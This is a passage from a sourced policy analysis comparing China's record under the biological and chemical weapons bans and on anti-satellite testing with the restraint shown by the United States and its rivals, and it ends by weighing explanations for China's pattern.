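In August 2026, two years after the suspension, Jiang was still urging the two governments to establish strategic dialogues and cited the agreement on human control as a precedent. Jiang listed more obstacles than Lin did, including trade disputes, American missile defences and Washington's refusal to formally accept that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. If Beijing shares this view, a pause in arms sales to Taiwan would remove the stated reason for the suspension but leave the older disagreements unresolved.

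## The biological and chemical weapons bans

American restraint on weapons often came with a condition, such as the clause that let Washington resume nuclear testing if any other country tested. But when President Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969, he committed the United States to destroying its stocks and limiting its research to defence, whatever other countries did. An international ban on biological weapons followed in 1972, without inspections. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons included them. China belongs to both, so its record offers some evidence of whether it behaves differently when inspectors can check its compliance.

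### What Nixon gave up

The State Department's Office of the Historian describes the 1969 decision as unilateral. The United States gave up fairly little by making it. American officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle, because they act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries stood to gain more from a cheap weapon of mass killing.

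Nixon's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It renounced only their first use, and exempted riot-control agents and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. In February 1970 Nixon added toxins, the poisons that living things make, to the weapons the United States had given up.

Washington then backed a British draft that became the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory is breaking the ban depends largely on what the work is for. The convention did not create an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

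### The Soviet answer

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme had existed. The State Department (2025), in its annual arms control compliance report, says Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and still runs an offensive one.

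Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Jervis reasoned that a halt tests a rival's intentions if everyone can observe it, but nobody in Moscow could observe this one. The Soviet government appeared to be exploiting its rival's restraint, but its leaders may have thought they were still in a race, or they may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

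### China joins in 1984

China stayed outside the convention for twelve years and acceded on 15 November 1984, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It complained at the time that the text did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons and had no effective means of verification. China had joined the International Atomic Energy Agency that January, so its accession was probably part of a wider move into international institutions.

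How much China gave up depends on whether it had a biological weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records China's claim that it never had an active one. The State Department says China ran an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If China's claim is true, it gave up nothing by joining the convention. But if the State Department is right, China kept its weapons for fifteen years or more after Nixon gave up America's, then broke the convention for several years after joining it.

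Neither account fits the pattern of China's nuclear tests, which was to join late. China says it had no programme to finish, while by the American account it accepted the ban with its programme still running. If that is right, the leaders who approved accession may have already decided to wind the programme down, or they may have seen no reason to hurry because no inspector would come, but public evidence doesn't settle the question.

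### The evidence of a past programme

According to the State Department's 2025 report, China produced biological weapons at two sites, in Beijing and in the central city of Lingbao. It reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the germs that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. The report says this production took place before China signed the convention in 1972. But China did not join until 1984, so it is unclear whether production ended before 1972 or before 1984.

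The end date matters more, because it determines whether China broke the convention. A 1993 State Department report alleged that Chinese activities continued after 1984. The 2022 edition said offensive work ended in 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022), and the 2025 edition says "at least the late 1980s". The department has not published the intelligence behind any of these dates.

China has had a chance every year to correct the record in its declarations to the convention's other members. In 1987 members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories, and they later added a form for declaring past offensive programmes. Members have made a political commitment to file these declarations but have no legal duty to do so. China has filed every year since 1989, which is a better record than most. In 2024 only about three in five members filed. But China's declarations have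 never mentioned an offensive programme or described Beijing or Lingbao as weapons sites.

The State Department also says it lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed what was left of the programme, as Article II of the convention requires. This is a weaker claim than saying China still has the weapons. China could not easily disprove it, because showing that it had dismantled the programme would mean admitting that it had one.

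The case for a past programme is plausible but rests largely on US government claims. American officials have maintained these claims for more than thirty years, under presidents of both parties, and have named specific places and agents. No outsiders have been able to inspect the sites.

### The evidence of a present breach

The American wording on China's current work has changed repeatedly.

| Report | What it said about China's biological activities |
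|---|---|
| 2015 | Some had potential civilian and military uses, but the information did not establish a breach |
| 2017 | Cited no violation |
| 2020 | Some had potential military applications |
| 2021 | Dropped the word "potential" |
| 2022 | Dual-use work raised concerns under Article I, the convention's main ban |
| 2025 | Work with "potential" weapons applications, including toxin research, raised concerns under Article I |

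The Arms Control Association gives the 2015 and 2017 wording, and the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank in Washington, quotes the 2022 report. The main change came in 2020, when the report expressed stronger concern than the year before, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted. The word "potential" was missing in 2021, and the Washington Times (2021) took this as a sign of new intelligence. One adjective is weak evidence for that, and the word was back by 2025.

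The reports grew harsher as relations between the two governments got worse. The wording alone can't show whether American officials had learned more about Chinese laboratories in those years or had become more willing to publish suspicions they already had.

The most specific current complaint is about toxin research. According to the 2025 report, Chinese institutions identify, test and characterise potent marine toxins, some of this work is for the military, and China leaves it out of its yearly declarations. The report also describes toxin and biotechnology research by Chinese military medical institutions in 2024 that could have weapons applications. According to the report, China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance such work, but it probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

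The Washington Times (2024) describes a Chinese paper from March 2014, funded by the country's main science foundation, that named anatoxins, saxitoxins and tetrodotoxin (the pufferfish poison) as potential biological weapons. The paper shows that Chinese scientists know what these toxins could do, and that knowledge does not breach the ban on biological weapons. An army doctor who wanted to treat poisoned soldiers would study the same toxins and might well publish the same list, while a government secretly developing a weapon would have good reason not to publish.

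The report makes a weaker charge against China than against Russia and North Korea, which it says have offensive programmes and are violating the convention. It does not say that China has such a programme now, only that China's conduct "raises concerns", which is close to the language it uses for Iran. The dispute over whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan does not strengthen the charge, since American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that the virus was not developed as a weapon.

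China rejects even the limited charge. Its embassy in Washington called the 2024 findings false and accused the United States of inventing threats to justify containing other countries. But Chinese officials have also avoided discussing the matter. They missed a planned meeting on compliance with the convention, citing technical problems, and *The Washington Times* reported in 2022 that they had refused to meet for a second year in a row. A government with nothing to hide might also refuse to answer to its rival, but refusing does not reassure Washington.

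### The ban on chemical weapons

Restraint on chemical weapons took a different course, because the two countries with the largest stockpiles negotiated it. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but resumed in 1987, the year Gorbachev announced that Soviet production had ended. On 1 June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush agreed that both countries would stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with inspections. The agreement never took effect, but the United States did stop production. In May 1991 Bush promised that once a worldwide ban was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation.

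The Chemical Weapons Convention came out of talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which China had joined in 1980. Chinese diplomats wanted the countries with the biggest stocks to destroy them first, as they did in nuclear talks. They also worried that other states would use short-notice inspections to spy. But China had something to gain from this treaty. During the Second World War the Japanese army used chemical weapons widely in China and left about 700,000 chemical munitions behind. The convention requires a state that abandoned such weapons in another country to pay for destroying them and to supply the experts and equipment. By December 2014 workers had recovered about 50,800 of the munitions and destroyed about 37,400. China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines.

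China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature. It deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the convention took effect. Russia ratified that November.

The shared date suggests that China was matching the United States, and China's record on the test ban supports this. China signed both treaties early. It ratified the chemical ban along with Washington, and it has not ratified the test ban, which the US Senate rejected. The evidence is not conclusive, because both governments faced the same deadline in April 1997. Countries that joined in time would help set up the new inspectorate and avoid limits on trading some chemicals. The biological ban doesn't fit the pattern, since the United States ratified it in 1975 and China joined nine years later.

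### What inspectors have seen

The chemical convention requires each member to declare its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then visit declared sites to check the declarations. A member can also ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

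China has declared that it destroyed all its factories for making chemical agents and now does only defensive research. Its November 2025 white paper, as published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian plants. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect. China says it has declared more industrial plants and received more inspections than any other member. Its large chemical industry accounts for much of this, so the total is better evidence that China admits inspectors than that it is unusually open.

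The United States still has doubts about China's compliance, and has at times suspected it of running a secret chemical weapons programme. More recently, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department could not determine whether China had met all its obligations, because of Chinese research on toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents. Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, such as powerful painkillers, that a weapon could release to incapacitate people. The United States raised the matter again at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024.

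### One ban with inspectors, one without

| | Biological ban, no inspections | Chemical ban, routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| China on its own past | Says it never had an active programme | Declared former production sites, which it says it has destroyed |
| What outsiders can check | Yearly forms that nobody verifies | Declared sites, through 701 visits by the end of 2024 |
| American finding on China | Past programme not accounted for, toxin research raises concerns | Cannot tell whether China meets all its obligations |
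| American finding on Russia | Has an offensive programme | Has an undeclared programme and has used chemical weapons |

China's recorded conduct under the two bans differs most in what it has admitted. It acknowledged having once made chemical weapons under the chemical ban, which has inspectors, but has acknowledged no weapons programme under the biological ban, which has none. If the United States is right that China had a biological weapons programme, inspections are a likely reason for the difference. A false declaration about a chemical factory breaches a binding duty, and an inspector might discover it, while submitting an incomplete form under the biological ban carries little risk. If China never had a biological weapons programme, it was equally honest under both treaties, and the comparison is not evidence about the effect of inspections.

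The chemical ban also gave China a reason to cooperate that the biological ban did not, because it made Japan pay to clean up the chemical weapons it had left in China. China could hardly demand that Japan comply while hiding its own chemical weapons factories.

Russia's record suggests that inspections don't guarantee good behaviour. It accepted the same inspections, and inspectors watched it destroy the stockpile it had declared. The United States still accuses it of keeping an undeclared programme and of using a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Routine visits go to declared sites, so they can't find a small laboratory that a government is hiding. They are better at exposing large stocks and factories, and American complaints about China are mildest in those areas.

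Inspections also narrow the accuser's doubts. The American findings on China are uncertain under both treaties, but under the chemical ban, which has inspections, the doubts cover only a few kinds of research. Under the biological ban, they extend to an entire programme that may have ended almost forty years ago.

### Why nobody checks the biological ban

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of specific ingredients, which inspectors can trace through factories and trade records. A few vials of bacteria can grow into a usable quantity within days, in the same kind of tanks used to make vaccines. A state could destroy the batch before inspectors arrived and keep only a sample.

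From 1995 the members nevertheless tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States, which had been the first to give up the weapons, blocked these checks by rejecting the draft. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. According to the National Security Archive, it also objected that the protocol could affect research it considered defensive and put companies' confidential information at risk. Many scientists and arms control specialists criticised the decision.

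China says it wants the kind of biological weapons protocol that Washington turned down. Its 2025 white paper calls for a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism" and a dedicated international agency for biological arms control. Beijing risks little by supporting a protocol while the United States opposes it. In the test-ban talks, China said it favoured verification but fought to make inspections hard to approve, and it might do the same here. But it accepts hundreds of inspections under the chemical weapons ban, so it doesn't object to inspectors on principle. Washington could find out what China would accept by reopening the negotiations.

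In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain what the system would examine. China's white paper, published two months later, did not mention the idea in its section on biosecurity and repeated the call for a protocol. Both governments therefore say they favour verification, but China wants a treaty with its own institutions, while the United States has proposed a technology.

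The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a new body that would combine remote monitoring with limited visits and grade each country's compliance on a scale instead of declaring it guilty or innocent. Countries could appeal their grades. The members would choose methods by weighing how much each would deter cheating against its cost. Grades might suit China's case better than the State Department's yearly statements of concern, because they could distinguish a missing declaration from a weapon.

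The members already have places to discuss such ideas. They meet for three days each year (United Nations, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), and a working group they set up in 2022 has met for additional weeks to consider how to strengthen the convention, including compliance and verification. But the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, reported after an April workshop that the convention had proved incapable of dealing with suspicions about its most powerful members.

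Unofficial contacts have gone better. In February 2026, after talks between specialists from the two countries, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement (NTI and CACDA 2026). They asked governments to make a shared priority of stopping terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing biology, and to assess new risks together, including those from the use of AI in the life sciences. The two sides were probably able to agree because neither step would require either government to open a military laboratory to the other.

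## Anti-satellite tests and the 2022 US pledge

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own ageing weather satellites and broke it into thousands of pieces. Neither superpower had run such a test for about twenty years. In April 2022 the United States promised never to run one again and asked other countries to do the same. China refused, but it is not known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007.

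### How a missile destroys a satellite

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft that hits a satellite without going into orbit. According to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from an American space-security non-profit, the rocket releases a small guided craft called a kill vehicle, which finds the satellite with its own sensors and steers into its path. It needs no explosive because the speed of the collision does the damage. American intelligence calls China's version the SC-19. It is a modified DF-21 medium-range missile that can probably reach 1,000 to 1,500 km, high enough to hit most satellites in low Earth orbit, the band closest to the planet.

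Interceptors that stop long-range missiles work in nearly the same way as anti-satellite weapons. Satellites are easier targets than missiles because they follow predictable paths, can barely manoeuvre and carry no decoys, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. A country with good missile defences therefore already has most of what it needs to attack satellites.

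The wreckage is dangerous because of its speed. An object in low orbit travels at about 7.5 km a second, and two objects on crossing paths can meet at 10 km a second or more. At that speed, an aluminium pellet one centimetre across carries as much energy as a family car travelling at 35 km an hour. The fragments spread around the Earth and threaten every satellite that crosses their paths, including those of the country that carried out the test. Nobody can clear the fragments away, so they stay in orbit until traces of air slow them enough to fall and burn up. This takes longer after a higher collision because the air is thinner.

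| Destroyed satellite | Trackable pieces | How long they stayed up |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 3,536 | Over 2,500 still in orbit 18 years later |
| United States, 2008 | About 175 | Briefly, since the satellite was already falling |
| India, 2019 | Hundreds | One left after three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 1,800 | A third left after nearly a year |

China's test did the most lasting harm because it took place at 865 km, well above the other three. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all tests by the four countries, about half of them from this one test. The test also produced roughly nine-tenths of the 2,773 pieces still in orbit. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 864* (2022), a draft resolution, cites a prediction that 79 per cent of the Chinese debris would still be in orbit after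 a century. That now looks too pessimistic, since nearly three in ten pieces came down in the first 18 years, but the rest will remain a hazard for decades.

Russia's test in 2021 forced the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to take shelter. In June 2022 the station had to move to avoid debris from the same test.

### China ends a long pause

The United States and the Soviet Union both tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. In 1985 an American F-15 fighter destroyed a satellite with a missile. The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests a few years earlier, and neither country resumed testing for the next two decades, although no treaty banned the tests. Both had already shown that they could destroy a satellite. China had not done so until its 2007 test, long after its rivals had stopped.

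Beijing said nothing in public for twelve days, then confirmed the test but explained little. The simplest explanation is that its engineers had reached the next step in a programme. Secure World Foundation (2013) likened the Chinese series to those the United States and Russia had run before. In July 2005 China fired the SC-19 without a target. In February 2006 the interceptor passed close to a satellite without hitting it, and outsiders do not know whether it was supposed to hit. The third test destroyed its target. This explains the timing, but not why China chose a target so high up when it could have tested the guidance against a falling missile, as it later did.

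China also had a military reason to want the weapon, because American forces depend heavily on satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes China's space weapons as part of an effort to deter and control American forces in the Indo-Pacific, though this is a rival's account, from a service whose job is to counter the threat.

China may instead have wanted to push Washington into negotiating a treaty against weapons in space by showing what could happen without one. Its twelve days of silence count against this, since a government sending a message would presumably have had a statement ready. If that was the aim, it failed, because the United States opposed the draft treaty that China and Russia proposed the next year and, as the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* notes, offered no alternative.

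The test gave China a weapon but little advantage over the United States, which could still destroy satellites after two decades without tests. In 2008 the Americans used an ordinary missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed spy satellite, saying that they wanted to protect people on the ground. It is also unclear whether anyone had asked China to hold back. The New York Times reported in April 2007 that Washington had known of the missile test and kept silent.

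### Later tests without debris

China kept testing interceptors. The Secure World Foundation's fact sheet lists ten known or suspected tests since 2007, none of which left debris in orbit.

| Date | What is known |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Interceptor hit a ballistic missile about 250 km up |
| January 2013 | China announced another missile interception |
| May 2013 | A rocket climbed to about 30,000 km; China called it a scientific experiment |
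| July 2014 | China announced a missile interception; Washington called it a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite missile |
| October 2015 and July 2017 | Witnesses photographed the trails; unnamed American officials spoke of a new interceptor, the DN-3 |
| February 2018 | China announced a missile interception; the same officials linked it to the DN-3 |
| February 2021, June 2022 and April 2023 | China announced tests of missile interception |

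A ballistic missile never goes into orbit, so when an interceptor hits one in a test, the wreckage falls back to Earth. Outsiders can't tell whether such a test is practice for missile defence or for attacking satellites, and it may be both. By April 2021, American intelligence had concluded that China had fielded ground-based missiles intended to destroy satellites in low orbit.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences said that a rocket launched in May 2013 had released barium powder more than 10,000 km up. But its trajectory fitted a missile test better than a scientific launch, and a satellite photograph taken the month before showed what looked like a mobile missile launcher at the site. Nobody has published proof that it was a weapons test. The analyst Wang Ting thought the most likely targets for such a weapon were the American satellites over Asia that watch for missile launches.

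### What the United States gave up in 2022

Russia's anti-satellite test of 15 November 2021 prompted the American pledge. Audrey Schaffer, then director for space policy at the National Security Council, later said that it "really spurred us to action". On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the United States was the first spacefaring nation to make such a pledge. The pledge did not depend on China or Russia doing the same.

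Each word in that phrase narrows the promise. The United States may still build and deploy anti-satellite missiles, and may still test them against a falling missile or an empty point in space. It may destroy a satellite with a weapon that is already in orbit, and in a war it may use any of these weapons. For *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), Ching Wei Sooi interviewed diplomats and experts from several countries, including China and Russia. An official from an allied country told Sooi that Washington chose the wording to keep some freedom to operate in space.

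The United States gave up very little with the pledge. In *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, Panda and Silverstein (2022) point out that it largely formalized American practice since 2008. They add that if Washington wanted new anti-satellite weapons, it would probably choose other kinds, because a missile strike causes damage that nobody can control or reverse. The Pentagon was among the pledge's earliest supporters. Because the United States has so many satellites, it also had more to gain than most countries from reducing debris in orbit.

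In one respect, the pledge was a better test of how a rival responds to restraint than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Everyone can see whether a country is keeping the pledge, because tracking stations soon detect the debris from a destroyed satellite.

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia in October. France became the ninth on 29 November. SpaceNews noted that none of the nine had an active programme of anti-satellite tests. By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States, but China, Russia and India, the other three countries that had destroyed a satellite, had not.

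Washington also took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to refrain from destructive tests, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). A vote in favour did not commit a country to anything, which helps explain why many more countries voted for the resolution than made the pledge.

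### China's objections

In October 2022 China joined Russia and five other governments in a statement that called the US pledge "a step in the right direction" but "insufficient". Its delegates were harsher elsewhere, and one called the American initiative "a cheat move".

#### It leaves the weapons alone

China complained that the pledge covered only testing and ignored the development, production, deployment and use of anti-satellite weapons. The complaint is accurate and a good reason to ask for a broader pledge, but it is a weak reason to refuse this one. China could have made the same pledge without giving up any weapons or cancelling any test it has run since 2007, including the interceptor tests of June 2022 and April 2023, which came after the American pledge.

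#### A treaty would be better

China argues that only a legally binding agreement can prevent an arms race in space, and that it has already proposed one. China and Russia presented a draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban placing weapons in space and threatening or using force against objects there.

The draft has the same gap that China found in the pledge. It would forbid attacking a satellite, but not building or testing a ground-launched missile for that purpose. France has criticised it for leaving out threats from the ground, and Panda and Silverstein note that neither Beijing nor Moscow accepts that ground-launched missiles are space weapons. The United States also objects that the draft does not properly define a weapon in space and has no strong means of verification. Verification matters a great deal in orbit, where a robotic arm that removes debris could also cripple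 a satellite. The draft would therefore let China keep its best-proven weapon while banning the orbital interceptors it fears the United States will build.

American proposals are just as selective, since the pledge limits a kind of test that the United States no longer needs and does not limit the systems it may want. But a country can support both the pledge and binding agreements. The UN resolution itself called for further steps towards such agreements, and Brazil supported both the resolution and a Russian-backed promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, as China could have done.

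#### It favours countries that have already tested

At the United Nations, China warned that voluntary limits on testing would discriminate between states. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022), in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, report that opponents of these limits stressed that the United States already had the capability. China had it too, so a halt to testing would have preserved China's lead over every country that had never hit a satellite, much as the NPT preserved its standing as a nuclear power. Iran also made the discrimination argument, and had better grounds for it.

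The unnamed Chinese expert whom Sooi interviewed was more candid. The expert said that a country with a proven weapon has no technical reason to test it again, but might do so in a crisis to show its determination. In the expert's account, the United States wanted to take that option away, and China's refusal was "just a preference to retain the possibility" of a test and did not mean it was planning one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' essay, such a test would probably not work as a signal, because the debris would hurt friends and bystanders as much as the adversary.

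The expert also pointed to the 2008 satellite shootdown, which the United States described as a safety measure and never called a weapons test. Washington could destroy another satellite and describe it the same way. The criticism is fair because the pledge does not define a test.

Finally, the expert said it was "very hard for China to support a United States initiative and vice-versa". A diplomat from another country agreed that China had stayed out mainly for political reasons. These are two people's opinions, but unlike the formal objections, they explain why China voted against a resolution whose purpose it had called a step in the right direction. India, which had similar complaints, only abstained.

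### Why China has not destroyed another satellite

China refuses to make the US pledge, but its conduct since 2007 has been consistent with it. China cannot have been matching the pledge, because it stopped its own tests fifteen years before the US made it. It might have been matching American practice, since neither country has destroyed a satellite after 2008. But India tested in 2019 and Russia in 2021. If China had been holding back only because others did, these tests would have given it an excuse to resume. It did not answer either with a test of its own, although India is a rival.

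A better explanation is that China did not need more tests. It had already proved the weapon, and it can keep its crews trained and its guidance systems tested by intercepting missiles. According to the Center for Global Security Research (2025), China is also focusing more on "soft-kill" weapons, which disable a satellite without smashing it and carry less risk of escalation.

China also has reasons to avoid a destructive test even if it needed one. Panda and Silverstein note that it increasingly uses low orbit for commercial, scientific and military purposes, and debris would endanger all of these. The Chinese expert said that international pressure and legal liability already discouraged such tests, with or without the American initiative. If so, other countries' disapproval of China's own test has had some effect on it, but their example has not.

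The May 2013 test helps a little to separate lack of need from these drawbacks as explanations. China had never hit anything near the altitude that rocket reached, so it still had something to prove there, but as far as outsiders know it has not tried. Debris that high would stay up almost indefinitely, close to the orbit that many countries use for communications. But the weapon may not have been ready, and the Secure World Foundation considers it still experimental. Better evidence may be coming, because the foundation's 2026 report mentions accounts of a new Chinese interceptor. If China also proves that one without destroying a satellite, the drawbacks will look like a larger part of the explanation.

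### Golden Dome and satellites that approach each other

It is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by the pledge. Early in 2025, Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* urged the administration to keep it, arguing that the United States would suffer most if it broke the pledge and rivals did the same. Since then, Washington has put more emphasis on dominance in space. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Space Force is speeding up its deployment of anti-satellite weapons and is fielding three electronic jammers, which the pledge allows because they leave no debris.

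Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is harder to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge because it includes interceptors based in orbit. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, writes that these would be the first weapons any state has openly deployed there. They could also attack satellites, and because they would not rise from Earth, the pledge's wording would not cover destroying a satellite with one. In 2022 China complained that the Americans were giving up one kind of test while keeping their freedom to put weapons in space. Golden Dome makes that complaint look stronger. Raju doubts that the interceptors will work well, and independent estimates of the cost run from $161 billion to $542 billion, so they may never be built in large numbers.

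China has been practising close approaches between satellites. In March 2025 American officials said that five Chinese spacecraft had rehearsed "dogfighting". Raju disputes the word, because all five were China's own and there was no evidence that they were preparing for combat. China had also launched a craft in January 2025 to test refuelling in orbit. When it manoeuvred near another satellite in June and November, American experts speculated about its purpose because Beijing had said nothing about the mission. The United States also carried out close approaches that year, with Britain in September and with France in December. A satellite that can refuel or inspect another could also damage it, and there is no clear rule on how near a foreign satellite it may come.

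Diplomacy has stalled on both sides. In November 2025 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and Washington cited the resolution's mention of the Chinese-Russian draft treaty as a reason. In more recent UN talks, some governments have suggested turning the 2022 pledge into a binding ban on tests that create debris. This would address China's complaint that the pledge has no legal force. But the Chinese expert told Sooi that a less comprehensive treaty would not be worthwhile after decades of work, which suggests that the lack of legal force was never the main obstacle.

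## Which explanation fits all the cases

China tested nuclear weapons for nearly four years after the United States stopped, signed the chemical weapons ban the day it opened for signature, and has never accepted a limit on warheads. The table below compares these and the other cases. The delay is the time between a rival's restraint and China's own halt or promise. Governments or specialists disagree about the entries marked "disputed".

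| Activity | What rivals gave up | China's response | Delay in years | What China did meanwhile | Cost of joining | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air | Treaty ban, 1963 | Last such test 1980, promise 1986, never joined | 23 | Tested in the air from 1964 | Low, as it had moved underground | Late joining |
| Spreading nuclear weapons | NPT, 1968 | Acceded 1992 | 24 | Helped Pakistan towards a bomb | Low, as it kept its arsenal | Late joining |
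| Biological weapons | American renunciation, 1969 | Acceded 1984 | 15 | Had a weapons programme (disputed) | None if it had no programme (disputed) | Unclear |
| Destroying satellites | Superpower tests ended by the mid-1980s; American pledge, 2022 | One destroyed in 2007, none known since; refuses the pledge | Not joined | Tested interceptors on missiles | Little | Own reasons |
| Medium-range missiles | INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019 | Declined to join | Not joined | Built a force of over 2,000 missiles, by an American count | Most of that force | Exploiting (disputed) |
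| Missile exports | Western export rules, 1987 | Promises from 1991, published controls 2002 | 4 | Sold missiles and parts | Export earnings | Bargain |
| Making plutonium for weapons | Halts from 1988 to 2010, all declared | Stopped about 1991, never declared it | None | Made little or none | No new plutonium for warheads | Own reasons |
| All nuclear tests | Halts by the other four, 1990 to 1992 | Last acknowledged test and signature 1996; alleged test 2020 (disputed) | 4 to 6 | Nine tests | Real, as it had unfinished designs | Late joining |
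| Chemical weapons | Superpower deal to end production, 1990 | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | 3 | Unknown | Inspections and disclosure of old factories | Matching (disputed) |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Withdrawals, 1991 | No pledge | Not joined | Had almost none | Little | Own reasons |
| Long-range warheads | Cuts from 1991, cap until 2026 | Refused limits | Not joined | Small arsenal to 2019, then rapid growth | Disclosure and lasting inferiority | Own reasons to 2019, then disputed |
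| New nuclear sales to Iran | Nothing comparable | Ended them, 1997 | None | Not applicable | Customers and an oil supplier's goodwill | Bargain |

In the two rows marked "bargain", China traded a concession for something it wanted from Washington, so they fit none of the four ways of responding to restraint. China matched restraint in only one case, and both governments faced the same deadline then, which may explain the match.

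Five explanations compete to account for the pattern. Each makes a prediction that the cases can contradict.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| China has finished with the activity | It joins soon after its own programme ends, and not before |
| China lacks money or technology | It holds back while it is poor and expands once it is not |
| China dislikes standing alone | It joins when it is almost the last one outside, and refuses when it has company |
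| Others press or pay it | It concedes after particular threats or offers, and less so when they end |
| China fears being locked in | It refuses whatever would fix its inferiority or expose its forces, and accepts other limits |

### Finished with the activity

China's early record fits this explanation well. Six years after its last atmospheric test, it promised not to conduct any more, and it joined the NPT when Pakistan no longer depended on it for the essentials of a bomb. In the 1990s it seems to have hurried to finish its underground tests. Gill and Medeiros point out that 32 of China's 45 tests took place in May, June, September or October. Its tests of August 1995 and July 1996, shortly before the test ban, fell outside those months.

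But the test ban is also a problem for the explanation. China's armed forces and weapons laboratories argued that the country was "not technically ready" to sign, and the leadership overruled them. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was the first time China had agreed with other states to cap its weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. A government that cared only about military advantage would have had good reason to keep testing, since three years of Chinese tests had not led the Americans or Russians to resume theirs.

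In 1999 China's State Council claimed that Chinese scientists had mastered both the neutron bomb and the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the tests of the 1990s were less necessary than they looked, and China gave up less by signing the test ban. But Beijing was answering an American congressional report that accused it of stealing warhead designs, so it had a reason to claim early success. Zhang's technical history dates the small warheads to the 1990s.

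Satellites contradict the explanation more directly. China has no evident need to destroy another one, yet it refuses to promise that it won't.

### Short of money or technology

In 1996, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* named four things that would decide whether China built a larger arsenal: its thinking about doctrine, its resources, its arms control commitments and American strategic decisions. Resources explain some of what followed. China waited decades for the mobile solid-fuel missiles its commanders had wanted since the 1970s, and built its silo fields only after it became rich.

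Lack of means doesn't explain why the number of warheads barely rose between 1995 and 2014, when money was no longer scarce. Poverty also didn't stop China from exploding megaton bombs during the Cultural Revolution. Lack of means doesn't explain well why China joined treaties, either. A shortage can delay a weapon, but it gives a government no reason to give up the right to build it later, and China accepted most of its limits in the 1980s and 1990s, while its economy was growing quickly.

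### Not wanting to stand alone

A government can change its arms control policy by adapting, which means finding better methods of pursuing the same goals, or by learning, which means changing its goals or its beliefs about the world. Alastair Iain Johnston, the Harvard political scientist whose work on Chinese nuclear doctrine Hua disputed, applied this distinction to China in the 1990s and concluded that the country was mostly adapting.

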